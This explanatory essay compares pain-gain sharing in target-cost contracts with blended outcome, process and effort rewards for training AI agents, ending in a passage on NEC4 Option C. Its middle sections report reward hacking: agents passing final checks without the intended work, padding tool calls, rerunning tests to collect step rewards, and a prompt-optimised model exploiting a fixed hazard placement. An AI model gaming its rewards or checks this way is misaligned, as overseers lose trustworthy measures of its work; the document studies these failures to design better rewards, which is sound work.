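# Target-cost and pain-gain sharing contracts, and blended rewards for training AI agents

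## What a target-cost contract is, and the question it raises for training AI agents

A target-cost contract is a way of paying for work whose cost is hard to predict at the outset. The client and the supplier agree on an estimate, called the target cost. The client then reimburses what the supplier actually spends, and the two split any overrun or saving against the estimate by a formula fixed in advance. In construction this split is called pain-gain share, where the pain is the overrun and the gain is the saving. New Zealand Government Procurement's *Target Cost Contract* (2019), an information sheet for public buyers, describes the main aim as giving the supplier a financial incentive to control costs.

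Researchers who train AI agents face a similar problem. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running code or querying a database. Researchers train it using numerical scores. If they score only the final result, the agent may learn to pass the check without doing the work. If they score activity, it may learn to take actions that don't help complete the task. Some researchers now blend scores for results, steps and effort, much as a target-cost contract blends two older ways of paying. The question is whether, and under what conditions, such blends reduce both problems.

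### Fixed price, cost-plus and target cost

Under a fixed-price contract, the client pays an agreed sum whatever the work turns out to cost. Under a cost-plus contract, the client reimburses the supplier's actual costs and pays a fee for profit that does not rise with those costs. The rewritten US Federal Acquisition Regulation (the *FAR Overhaul*) makes fixed prices the default and allows cost reimbursement only where buyers cannot define the work or estimate its cost well enough to set a fixed price. An executive order of April 2026 also requires the agency head to approve a written justification for many large contracts that do not use a fixed price.

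Neither fixed-price nor cost-reimbursement contracts suit big, uncertain projects well. A fixed price puts the risk on the supplier, which the legal guide *Pain and gain* calls a recipe for disputes and financial failure. Cost reimbursement takes that risk off the supplier, but according to the guide it suits only simple, repetitive work or clients who can do without a firm budget. A target-cost contract is a compromise between the two. The older American text, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.101 General*, describes a range of contract types, from those that give the supplier full responsibility for costs to those that give it minimal responsibility, with incentive contracts in between.

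One formula covers the whole range:

**supplier's profit = fee + s × (target cost − actual cost)**

Here s is the share fraction, the part of each pound of overrun or saving that the supplier bears or keeps. The client pays the actual cost plus the supplier's profit. Suppose the target cost is £100 million, the fee is £8 million and s = 0.5, the even split that US defence buyers start from under DFARS PGI's *216.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts*. If the work costs £90 million, the supplier keeps half of the £10 million saving, so its profit is 8 + 5 = £13 million and the client pays £103 million. If the work costs £120 million, the supplier bears half of the £20 million overrun, so its profit is 8 − 10 = −£2 million, a loss, and the client pays £118 million.

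| Share fraction | Cost 90: supplier's profit | Cost 90: client pays | Cost 120: supplier's profit | Cost 120: client pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 (cost-plus) | 8 | 98 | 8 | 128 |
| s = 0.5 (even split) | 13 | 103 | −2 | 118 |
| s = 1 (fixed price) | 18 | 108 | −12 | 108 |

With s = 1, the client pays 108 in both cases, a fixed price equal to the target plus the fee. With s = 0, the supplier earns 8 in both cases, and the client bears the whole overrun or keeps the whole saving. Each extra pound of spending costs the supplier s pounds and the client 1 − s pounds. Real contracts add details, such as shares that change with the size of the overrun and disallowed costs, which the client does not reimburse.

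Each end of the range tempts the supplier in a different way. At s = 0 an extra pound of spending costs the supplier nothing, so it is tempted to pad costs and has no financial reason to send idle staff home, haggle over materials or fix a wasteful method. The temptation is stronger if the fee is a percentage of cost, because the supplier then earns more by spending more. A fee of 8% of actual cost would pay the supplier 7.2 when the work costs 90 and 9.6 when it costs 120, which is equivalent to s = −0.08 in the formula. US law bans that arrangement outright, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation repeats the ban.

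At s = 1 the supplier keeps every pound it saves. This is a good incentive when the saving comes from better planning, but it also tempts the supplier to cut quality in ways the client will not notice for ten years, such as using thinner concrete or skipping an inspection.

An intermediate split weakens both problems but cures neither. The supplier that finished for 90 and earned 13 may have found a cleverer way to do the same job, or it may have left out 10 of work that nobody will inspect. The formula pays 13 either way. Halving s from 1 to 0.5 cuts the reward for omitting that work from 10 to 5, but the supplier still gains by leaving it out, because the cost share doesn't distinguish good savings from bad ones. The contract has to protect quality in other ways, such as a specification, inspection or a separate payment for performance. The Federal Acquisition Regulation warns that a contract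 built around one goal (cost, technical performance or delivery) may jeopardise control over the others. How large s should be is a separate question that depends partly on how much risk the supplier can bear.

### How researchers score an agent in training

The training method discussed here is reinforcement learning, which textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduce as learning by interaction. The agent makes many attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores each attempt with a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent's internal parameters to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of tasks. Nobody has to show the agent how to do the job, but training reinforces whatever raised the score, including behaviour the researchers never meant to encourage.

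An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests or an answer matches the reference. It is usually easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show which of the agent's steps deserve credit.

A process reward scores the intermediate steps. Usually a second model evaluates whether each step of the agent's work was sound or useful. The agent gets much denser feedback, but that feedback depends on the second model's evaluations.

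An effort signal counts the resources an agent uses, measured in turns, tool calls (requests to an outside program such as a search engine) or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Researchers use it as a bonus to make an agent try harder, or as a penalty to make it stop sooner.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, turns these rewards into updates by comparing each attempt with other attempts at the same task. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a chemistry agent in *One Policy Is Enough*. For each question they sampled five attempts, subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts succeed and earn 1 while three fail and earn 0, the average is 0.4, and the rescaled rewards are about +1.2 for the successes and −0.8 for the failures. Training pushes the agent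 towards the successes and away from the failures. If all five succeed, every rescaled reward is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group.

That last case matters for blended rewards. If a tiny length penalty leaves four successful attempts with a score of 1.00 and a wordier success with 0.99, rescaling turns these scores into +0.5 for each of the four and −2 for the wordier one. Once an agent succeeds every time, its attempts differ only in effort, and GRPO magnifies that difference however small the penalty is.

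### Where the comparison holds and where it is weak

Unlike a supplier, which spends its own money until the client reimburses it, an agent in training spends nothing of its own. The company that runs the computers pays for the tokens, and they do not affect the agent's score unless the researchers include them. So outcome-only training rewards the result regardless of cost, as a fixed price does, but the agent does not bear the cost. The agent has the quality incentives of a fixed-price supplier whose client checks the work only at the end, and the cost incentives of a cost-plus supplier with s = 0. The same training run can therefore produce both gaming of the final check (passing the test or judge without doing the intended work) and effort inflation (steps, tokens or tool calls that add nothing to the result).

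Sometimes one behaviour shows both. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names emotions in its own words learned to give long lists of emotional terms. The metric behind the reward ignored synonyms, so near-duplicates carried no penalty and each extra word gave another chance of a match. The remedy was a length penalty, in three versions. If the reference has four words and the model gives eight, the harshest version yields a factor of 0.2 and the mildest about 0.67. Answers shorter than the reference earn no extra credit, so the penalty resembles a target-cost contract with a pain share but no gain share.

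The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also attributes agents' shortcuts to rewards on the final state, which leave the steps in between unconstrained. One of its examples is an agent that calls a search tool and then guesses the answer anyway. Researchers usually call such behaviour reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term only for exploits of a reward or a measurement, and treats them as one kind of "specification gaming", which means satisfying an objective as written without achieving its purpose.

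An agent takes shortcuts for a different reason than the supplier does, though. A builder skimps because concrete costs money. If an agent's score doesn't penalize effort, the agent gains nothing by saving it, and training reinforces a shortcut simply because the shortcut passes, perhaps more often than honest work does. Changing a cost share would address the builder's motive but not the agent's.

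Process rewards have a closer parallel in purchasing, which is payment by activity. The Federal Acquisition Regulation describes a research contract in which the government pays a fixed amount for a stated level of effort, whatever the results. Buyers may use it only when they cannot define the work clearly and have reasonable assurance that less effort would not achieve the result. Those conditions are sensible, but researchers who reward steps seldom check the equivalent. In an example from *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), if a judge model rewards an agent for repeated rounds of fixing and retrying, the agent can collect the reward by rerunning the same test command several times. The paper's countermeasure is a set of programmed checks for empty or repetitive commands. These checks can only lower the score, so the agent cannot earn reward by gaming them.

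Dariani and colleagues measured this effect on chemistry questions that need 3.15 tool calls on average. Each question comes with a reference list of the correct calls. One version of the reward was the share of reference calls the agent made, with no penalty for other calls. After training on it, the agent made 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats, and in 97% of episodes it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. It still scored nearly perfectly on that reward because it made over 98% of the reference calls. When trained with rewards that penalized surplus calls, the agent came within 0.1 of the reference number of calls and always finished.

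This is a clear demonstration of effort inflation, but it covers only one 7-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, and the fix depended on a list of correct calls, which most real tasks lack. Dariani and colleagues also tried an equal mix of the corrected call score and a score for the final answer. This did not help further and was the least stable version. A poor outcome measure adds noise to a blended reward, and this one required every number to match exactly, while the agent reported only 57% of them exactly and 92% to within 1%.

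An effort penalty resembles bearing part of the cost. If the reward is the outcome score minus a weight times the tokens used, the weight plays the role of s by setting how much each extra token lowers the agent's reward. It also has the same problem as s, because penalising effort does not protect quality. In the training of *S1-VL* (2026), a model that reasons about scientific images using tools, one part of the reward favoured few tool calls and gave full marks for none. The model stopped using tools. The developers then added a bonus for using at least one tool and changed the marks so that no calls earned zero, one call earned full marks and further calls earned less. They report that the collapse went away. But the new rule also rewards a tool call on questions that need none, which is presumably a milder distortion. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns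 more generally that each added component gives the agent something new to exploit.

In a contract, the target determines how much the buyer pays, and therefore whether the supplier signs. In GRPO, a reference budget (an estimate of the tokens or calls each task needs) has no effect if it enters the reward linearly. Every attempt at a task has the same budget, so the budget adds the same amount to all five scores, and subtracting the average removes it. The budget can change training under GRPO only if the reward's slope changes at the budget, for instance because the rule penalizes overruns but ignores savings.

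Other parts of the contracting problem have no obvious counterpart in training. A supplier bargains over the target, may turn the job down, and can go bankrupt if its share of an overrun is too large, which is a main reason for clients to carry part of the risk. It may also hold back because it expects good performance to bring a harder target next time, which is called the ratchet effect. An agent in ordinary training does not negotiate or need insurance against losses, because the researcher sets the score and the training procedure reinforces whatever scores well.

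### Paying a company that runs an agent

A training reward is a number used to change the agent, whereas a payment for an agent's work goes to a firm. The payment changes the agent only if the firm decides to change something, such as the model it uses or the length of answers it allows. Contract theory applies almost directly to these payments, because the firm has real costs and cares about profit.

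Promising an agent a bonus in its prompt belongs to neither setting. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour depends on its terms, and tests this in 240 runs with two models on 60 tasks. Incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A rule that changed the resources the agent received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The paper is a single-author preprint with few runs, and the second result does not show that the agent responded to a reward, since more resources would help even an agent indifferent to rewards.

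Most firms sell AI by the token or by subscription, which correspond to the two ends of the range. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that payment per token can encourage wordiness, while a subscription can encourage a provider to settle for lower quality to save costs. A price per token with a margin on each token is close to the percentage-of-cost fee that US law forbids, because profit rises with consumption. The client also canneasily audit the bill, since users see the bill but not the tokens, as *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) points out. Providers can also quietly send requests to a cheaper model. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) designs payments to deter this when customers may leave at any moment. The payment rises with the accumulated statistical evidence that the outputs came from the better model.

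Some sellers now charge by result. According to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, OpenAI has begun offering some large customers the option of paying only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support request. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) notes that the report rests on one unnamed source. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom, a customer-service software firm, priced its Fin agent at $0.99 per resolved conversation while expecting each to cost $1.21, a planned loss of 22 cents. Because the price did not depend on Intercom's costs, s = 1. Intercom therefore had a strong reason to cut those costs, and the definition of "resolved" mattered to the customer.

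When a client pays by result, the supplier's effort still depends on its share of the result. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a client who pays a share α of the output's value to a supplier who pays for all the tokens. Quality rises with the number of tokens x, with diminishing returns, as M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the model's maximum quality and k sets how quickly quality approaches it. The supplier stops when its share of the next token's benefit equals the token's cost c, so it starts work only if its share exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Above that share, quality is M(1 − τ/α), and the client does best by paying a share of √τ.

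When τ is 0.04, the client's best offer is a share of 0.2, and the supplier stops at 80% of the model's ceiling. If the supplier received the full value of its work, it would continue to 96%. Overlong reasoning disappears because nobody pays for it, but the supplier now stops too soon. A second threshold determines which model the supplier runs. If a cheap model is worth using at a lower share than a better one, the supplier switches to the better one only when its share is large enough, and sometimes no share is. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to pairs of real open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning algorithms playing client and supplier then settled close to the predicted contract. Because the market was simulated, this result supports the arithmetic more than it predicts how firms will behave.

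## How large a share of the overrun the supplier should carry

Raising the supplier's share, s, makes the supplier work harder to save money, but it also makes its profit depend more on events outside its control, such as bad ground or a jump in steel prices. Weitzman (1980), in *Efficient Incentive Contracts*, treated the choice of s as a trade-off between these two effects. A supplier that bears more risk wants a larger fixed fee, so a strong incentive costs the client money even if no savings follow. The best share depends on how uncertain the cost is, how much the supplier dislikes risk and how well it can hold costs down.

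### Effort against risk

A small model gives a formula of this kind. Let the actual cost be

**cost = β − e + noise**

Here β is what the job would cost if the supplier made no special effort, e is what it saves through effort, and the noise has an average of zero and variance σ². The client sees the total but not its parts. Saving e takes management time and trouble worth e²/2k, which the supplier cannot charge to the contract. The first savings therefore take almost no effort and later ones get steadily harder, and a larger k makes saving easier. The supplier also dislikes risk, so it values an uncertain profit with variance v at rv/2 less than a certain profit with the same average, where r is its risk aversion.

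Each pound saved adds s pounds to the supplier's profit, where s is its share of any saving or overrun. Once the supplier has saved e pounds, the effort of saving one more is as unwelcome to it as losing e/k pounds. It therefore stops when e/k equals s, having saved e = sk. Under a cost-plus contract (s = 0) it saves nothing, and under a fixed price (s = 1) it saves k.

To find the best share, add the two parties' positions together. The fee only moves money between them, so it drops out. What remains is the saving sk, less the cost of effort s²k/2, less the cost of the risk rs²σ²/2. This sum is largest where k − sk − rsσ² = 0, which gives

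**s = k / (k + rσ²)**

A supplier that doesn't mind risk (r = 0) should have a fixed price, and so carry the whole overrun. The supplier's share should be smaller when the cost is noisier or the supplier is more risk-averse, and larger when savings are easier to make.

In a hypothetical contract with k = 1 and rσ² = 0.5, the best share is 0.67. If one unit is £10 million, the supplier saves £6.7 million at a cost of £2.2 million in effort and £1.1 million in risk, leaving the two parties a joint gain of £3.3 million. A fixed price would produce a bigger saving, £10 million, but a gain of only £2.5 million, because the last savings cost almost as much effort as they are worth and the supplier carries all the risk. An even split gains £3.1 million, or 94% of the maximum. Small errors in s therefore reduce the gain only slightly here, which presumably helps explain why round splits like 50/50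 remain in use.

The model also assumes that the share s stays the same however large the saving. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, defend this with a result from their earlier work that the efficient contract is linear in the final result if the agent works continuously and can watch its results accumulate. With a lump-sum bonus for beating a target, a supplier that beats the target early has no reason to go on saving, and one that has fallen far behind gives up. A constant share avoids both problems because the supplier earns the same amount for each pound saved, whenever it saves it.

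### Savings that come out of quality

So far, the supplier could save money only by working better. Suppose it can also cut cost by an amount a by lowering quality, for example by using thinner concrete. Doing so costs the supplier a²/2m, for instance in the trouble of hiding it, and costs the client d·a. A larger m makes shortcuts easier, and d = 2 means that each pound saved this way costs the client two pounds in later repairs.

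The contract pays s for a pound saved by either route, so the supplier sets a = sm as well as e = sk. The parties' joint gain is now sk + sm − dsm, less the supplier's private costs of s²k/2 and s²m/2, less the risk cost of rs²σ²/2. The best share becomes

**s = (k − m(d − 1)) / (k + m + rσ²)**

With m = 0.5, d = 2 and the other numbers as before, it falls from 0.67 to 0.25. The table gives the results in millions of pounds, compared with cost-plus.

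| Share s | Joint gain, no shortcuts possible | Recorded saving, shortcuts possible | Joint gain, shortcuts possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 10.0 | −1.1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 15.0 | −5.0 |

At a share of 0.67, shortcuts raise the recorded saving from £6.7 million to £10 million. A client who judged the contract by its final cost would conclude that it was working well, even though the two parties together are £1.1 million worse off than under cost-plus.

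The best share depends on the harm d as much as on the ease of shortcuts. If d = 0, the "shortcut" is another honest saving, and the best share rises to 0.75. The share falls to zero at d = 3, and above that the formula gives a negative value, so the client should stay with cost-plus.

Besides lowering s, the client can inspect the work, which makes shortcuts harder and shrinks m. If inspection cuts m from 0.5 to 0.1, the best share recovers to 0.56, so a client who inspects well can use a stronger cost incentive. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's observation that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing and that firms using them often monitor quality carefully.

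In their own, broader model, an agent divides its attention among several tasks, some of which nobody can measure. Their leading example is paying teachers by test scores, which may draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. If attention to one task takes attention away from another that the client cannot measure, the client can use pay to encourage the second task only by weakening the reward for the first.

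Sometimes the best incentive is zero, and a fixed payment is best even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. A homeowner wants a contractor to be careful and courteous and also to finish on time, but can measure only the finishing date, and the job is worthless if the contractor pays no attention to care. The contractor enjoys its work up to a point, so it will put in some hours without a bonus, and it doesn't mind how it divides them, so it follows the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, gives it a reason to move all its attention to speed, which makes the job worthless.

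That conclusion depends on hours being perfectly interchangeable between tasks. In the model with thinner concrete, each further shortcut costs the supplier more than the last, so a small share does little damage and the best share is low but not zero. Real suppliers are probably closer to this model, because a builder with a reputation or a professional conscience won't abandon quality for a very small bonus.

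Ownership can also change how large the share should be. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare franchised fast-food restaurants with company-owned ones. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect it. In the terms used here, the franchisee bears part of d·a. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since franchisees and managers may differ in other ways.

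### When only the supplier knows what the job should cost

Both formulas treat the starting cost β as known. The supplier usually knows it better than the client and has a reason to exaggerate it, because a higher target raises the supplier's profit.

Competition is one remedy. *Bidding for Contracts* (McAfee and McMillan, 1986) models firms that submit sealed bids and then choose how hard to limit costs. Cost sharing makes the bidding more competitive. Suppose one firm expects to spend £90 million and its nearest rival £100 million. Under a fixed price, the cheaper firm can bid just under its rival and keep almost £10 million. If the client reimburses half the cost, the amounts the two firms must recover through their bids differ by only £5 million, so the winner keeps less. The paper concludes that the best linear contract is usually between fixed-price and cost-plus, can be fixed-price,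 and is never cost-plus. But its trade-off covers cost control, bidding and risk and leaves out quality, and in the model above cost-plus is best when d = 3.

Another remedy is to offer several contracts, which economists call a menu, and let the supplier choose. Each contract pairs a share with its own target and fee, and the supplier's choice indicates what it expects to spend. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) is the standard source for this idea.

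Suppose, for example, that the supplier is indifferent to risk and k is £20 million, so that under a fixed price it would save £20 million at a private cost of £10 million. Its starting cost is equally likely to be anywhere from £100 million to £130 million, and only the supplier knows the figure. The menu that minimises the client's expected payment sets a share of 1 for a supplier starting at £100 million and lowers it steadily to 0 at £120 million. Three of the menu's items, in millions of pounds, are these.

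| Starting cost | Share | Target | Fee | Expected cost | Supplier's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 120 or more | 0 | none | 0 | 120 or more | 0 |

A supplier starting at 100 would gain only 7.5 from the middle contract, so it takes the fixed price. A supplier starting at 110 would gain nothing from the fixed price, so it takes the middle contract. The client doesn't need suppliers to report their costs honestly, because each does best with the contract meant for it. In return, the client leaves the cheapest supplier a profit of 10 and gets less effort from the expensive ones. If the client raised the supplier's share of overruns in the middle contract, the middle supplier would work harder, but the cheapest supplier would find that contract more attractive, and the client would have to offer it a higher fixed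 price.

A menu with a different contract for every possible supplier is impractical. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, studied the simplest alternative, in which the supplier chooses between a fixed price and full reimbursement of its costs. According to Chu and Sappington's *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, he showed that in a plausible setting this menu secures at least three-fourths of the surplus that the fully optimal contract can.

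The same example reproduces that figure. A supplier accepts a fixed price if it covers the supplier's starting cost less k/2, the net gain from its best effort. If the client sets the price so that suppliers with starting costs up to x above the cheapest accept, it saves an average of (k − x)/2 on each of them compared with reimbursement. Its expected saving is therefore proportional to x(k − x)/2, which peaks at k²/8 when x = k/2. This is exactly three-quarters of the k²/6 that the full menu achieves. The best fixed price is £100 million, which suppliers with starting costs up to £110 million accept, and the client's expected saving is £1.67 million, against £2.22 million with the full menu. The ratio can change if starting costs are not spread evenly, for example if cheap suppliers are rare.

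Other work also favours simple sharing rules. The economist Garrett showed that when the client is unsure of the supplier's preferences, offering a choice between a fixed price and cost reimbursement minimises the client's worst-case expected payment. Brown and Sappington (2018), in *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation*, studied electricity distributors managing small local energy projects and found that letting them choose among sharing rules typically gains very little. They also found that the best share can rise as the distributor becomes more averse to risk, whereas in the formula k/(k + rσ²) it always falls. The formula's predictions about whether the share rises or falls therefore hold only under its own assumptions.

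Full reimbursement also encourages suppliers to pad their costs. In *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, Bougheas and Worrall (2001) analysed a monopoly that can inflate its costs to increase what the regulator pays back. The best scheme allows some padding, because eliminating it would mean paying low-cost firms more. When audits are expensive, low-cost firms take a fixed price and do not pad, while high-cost firms do. A client that offers a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement should therefore focus its audits on the suppliers who choose reimbursement.

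### Why many buyers choose one end of the range

Many private construction contracts are plain fixed-price or plain cost-plus, which is odd if intermediate shares are usually best. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, explain this by changes to the design. A complete design is expensive to prepare, but an incomplete one leads to changes during construction. Under a fixed price, each change means a costly renegotiation, whereas under cost-plus the client pays for the altered work. Their model favours cost-plus over a fixed price for more complex projects, and under some conditions one of the two extremes beats every intermediate contract.

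In the first example, the best share is worth £3.3 million more than cost-plus but only £0.8 million more than a fixed price. Any share above zero needs a target, which the parties must revise whenever the design changes. If those revisions cost more than £3.3 million in delay and argument, cost-plus is better. Any share below one requires the client to check the supplier's accounts, and if checking costs more than £0.8 million, the client should pay a fixed price. Both costs arise with any intermediate share, and adjusting s does not reduce them. Clients who want an intermediate share therefore need a cheap way to revise targets and verify costs.

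### A share of the value when the supplier runs an AI model

In Sreenivas and Larson's model, the supplier bears all its token costs and receives a share α of the output's value. Its contract is therefore fixed-price with respect to cost, and α affects only its revenue.

The client's best share, √τ, follows from the quality curve M(1 − e^(−kx)), in which k is now the speed at which quality approaches the model's ceiling M. The next of x tokens adds αMk·e^(−kx) to the supplier's pay and costs it c, so the supplier stops when e^(−kx) has fallen to c/(αMk), which is τ/α. The client keeps a fraction 1 − α of the resulting quality, or

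**client's payoff = M(1 + τ − α − τ/α)**

Raising α slightly costs the client the amount of the increase directly, but better work returns τ/α² times that amount. The cost and the gain are equal when α² = τ.

In the earlier example, with τ = 0.04 and a share of 0.2, the client keeps 0.64M. The supplier uses ln(5)/k tokens, exactly half the ln(25)/k it would use if it received the full value. This ratio holds for any τ when the share is √τ, since the logarithm of √τ is half the logarithm of τ. The supplier gains about 0.096M, so the parties together get 0.736M, which is 11.5% less than the possible 0.831M.

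The share is low in this model because the client has only one tool, α, both to motivate the supplier and to keep some of the value, and it accepts worse work to keep more. Risk plays no part. If the client could charge the supplier a fee for the right to do the work, it would set α = 1, the supplier would spend the efficient number of tokens, and the client would collect the whole surplus through the fee. Sreenivas and Larson rule this out in their main case by requiring that the supplier never pays the client.

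Cost sharing would lead the supplier to stop at the efficient point if the client could see and trust the token bill. The client would pay a fraction 1 − α of the bill, so the supplier would receive α times the value and bear α times the cost, and its stopping point would be efficient whatever α was. But in Sreenivas and Larson's setting, the client sees neither the tokens nor the model.

The choice of model can push the share well above √τ. In the paper's fitted values for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 on mathematics questions, the smaller model has a ceiling of 50% accuracy and the larger one 82%, at four times the price per token. If the client settles for the smaller model, its best share is 0.14 and it keeps about 37 points of value. The simple formula gives a share of 0.23 for the larger model, but the supplier would still choose the smaller one at that share, so the client would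 pay for the larger model without getting it. The supplier switches to the larger model at 0.367, and the client should offer that share because it then keeps about 45 points.

To test whether learners find these points, Sreenivas and Larson fitted the quality curves by running six small open models on 2,962 mathematics questions and 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. A learning program then played the supplier for 2,000 rounds of 16 questions, with a share drawn at random each round. It learned to switch models at a share of 0.409 for the Llama pair, compared with a predicted 0.367, and at 0.817 for two DeepSeek models, compared with a predicted 0.731. Most learned values were within 10 to 15% of the prediction.

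The set-up favoured the theory in several ways. For most pairs, the researchers picked the token price so that a switch would occur. They gave the supplier's program α and its logarithm as inputs, the form the theory predicts, and used a single random seed. The questions had known answers, and the client knew how the supplier's costs worked. When three larger language models played the supplier instead, with only a record of recent rounds, they chose the better model more often as the share rose, but all of them spent too few tokens.

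All these models also assume that whoever chooses the effort compares its own share with its own cost. Firms probably do, but the evidence on language models is mixed. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had a model choose between a sure reward for itself and paying to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. Uncovering the hazard helped the team, and the model received a stated share of the team's reward. In this setup, a self-interested agent should pay once its share exceeds 0.35 plus the price of uncovering the hazard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra all switched close to that threshold, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Sol never paid just below the threshold and always paid just above it.

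Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lost it reward, although it calculated the payoffs correctly every time. Its explanations sometimes accepted the loss to protect the other agent. No share rule would have changed its behaviour much. Su's prompt bonuses had no detectable effect on success. They asked models to do better at a task, while Malenfant's game offered a choice between two priced actions, which may explain why a stated incentive worked only in the game. Malenfant's partners were scripted and the payoffs existed only in the text, so the experiment shows that some models can follow a sharing formula, but not whether they would in paid work.

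The same game also produced a shortcut of the kind the quality model describes. When an optimiser rewrote the prompt of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its overall score, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the model almost stopped paying to uncover hazards. The rewritten prompt relied on the hazard always being the option with the highest visible value. When Malenfant changed where the hazards lay, success fell to 12.5% in one version and zero in another.

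### Paying to look more closely

Inspection makes shortcuts harder, but it also costs money. In Sreenivas and Larson's model, a fixed cost of checking every output leaves the best share unchanged, because it doesn't alter anyone's choice at the margin. But the client should not sign the contract if checking costs more than M(1 − √τ)², which is 0.64M in the example.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* studies a client who sees a cheap, rough signal of quality and then decides whether to pay for a proper inspection. The provider secretly chooses which model to run. Inspection can be necessary and still not worth its price. Suppose good work is worth 2 to the client and costs the provider 1, bad work is worth nothing, and the rough signal looks the same for both. If inspection costs 1, the client pays 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection and is left with nothing, although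 the work is worth more than it costs.

The researchers computed the best contract for recorded answers to 805 prompts by three OpenAI models. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with an answer from a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo. The best contract inspects only short answers. It pays $0.47 if a short answer beats the reference and $0.03 for a long answer without inspection. If a winning answer is worth $2, the client keeps $1.00 on average, 14% more than with the best contract that doesn't adapt. The length rule works because the cheaper GPT-4o Mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o. But the provider in this analysis can only choose among models. A real provider could also tell the cheaper model to be brief, which would make length a much less useful signal.

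The second experiment involved fixing software bugs, with two tests up front and eight more if the client paid for them. When the extra tests were cheap, the client paid for them under the best contract after both initial tests passed. When they cost more, the client paid for them only after both had failed, presumably because the best model seldom fails twice and the client would rarely have to pay. When they cost more still, the client didn't use them at all. If the two rounds of tests are independent, the client needs to pay for only one combination of results. If the tests are correlated and there are many possible models, finding even an approximately best contract is computationally intractable.

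There is no best contract with random inspection unless it is restricted. The client could save on inspections by checking one job in ten and paying ten times as much when the inspection goes well, then save more by checking one in a hundred and paying a hundred times as much, and so on. A provider with any dislike of risk would refuse such large, rare payments, for the same reason that rσ² lowers the share in the first formula. In the paper, a best contract exists if either the client cannot commit in advance to how often it will inspect, or an inspection can only reduce the payment, much as in an audit under a target-cost contract, where the client disallows improper costs. With either restriction, random inspection costs the client no more than a fixed inspection rule, and sometimes less.

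## Standard target-cost contracts in British construction, and HS2

British clients rarely draft a target-cost contract from scratch, and most public clients start from Option C of the NEC4 Engineering and Construction Contract, which belongs to a family of standard forms. The Joint Contracts Tribunal (JCT), whose forms are more common in private building, recently added a target-cost contract to its 2024 edition. On a real project the parties argue over both the target and the cost, which the profit formula treats as known numbers, so much of each standard form consists of rules for settling them.

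### From tender to final share under NEC4 Option C

The supplier first writes an activity schedule, which divides the project into items and prices each one. The total is the supplier's tender and becomes the first target once the client accepts it. Hide (2023), in *Focus on Engineering and Construction Contract (ECC) options C & D*, says the schedule has no other purpose under Option C. The publisher, NEC, tells buyers that the client pays as the supplier completes each activity, but Hide says that method belongs to the fixed-price Option A. The lawyer King gives the same account of the previous edition in *NEC 3 and Target Cost Contracts*.

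Under Option C, the client reimburses the supplier's Defined Cost, the contract's term for listed costs such as people, equipment, materials and subcontractors. Each payment, made about once a month, covers the costs the supplier can prove it has paid, plus a forecast of what it will pay by the next payment date. The client also pays a fee for overheads and profit, set as a percentage of Defined Cost. The client's project manager can inspect the supplier's accounts at any time.

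The fee in the earlier formula was fixed, but this one grows with spending. With an 8% fee and an even split, an extra £1 of cost earns the supplier 8p in fee and costs it 54p (half of £1.08) through the share. It therefore loses 46p, compared with 50p under a fixed fee. If the share falls to zero, the supplier earns 8p on a wasted £1, less any extra overheads.

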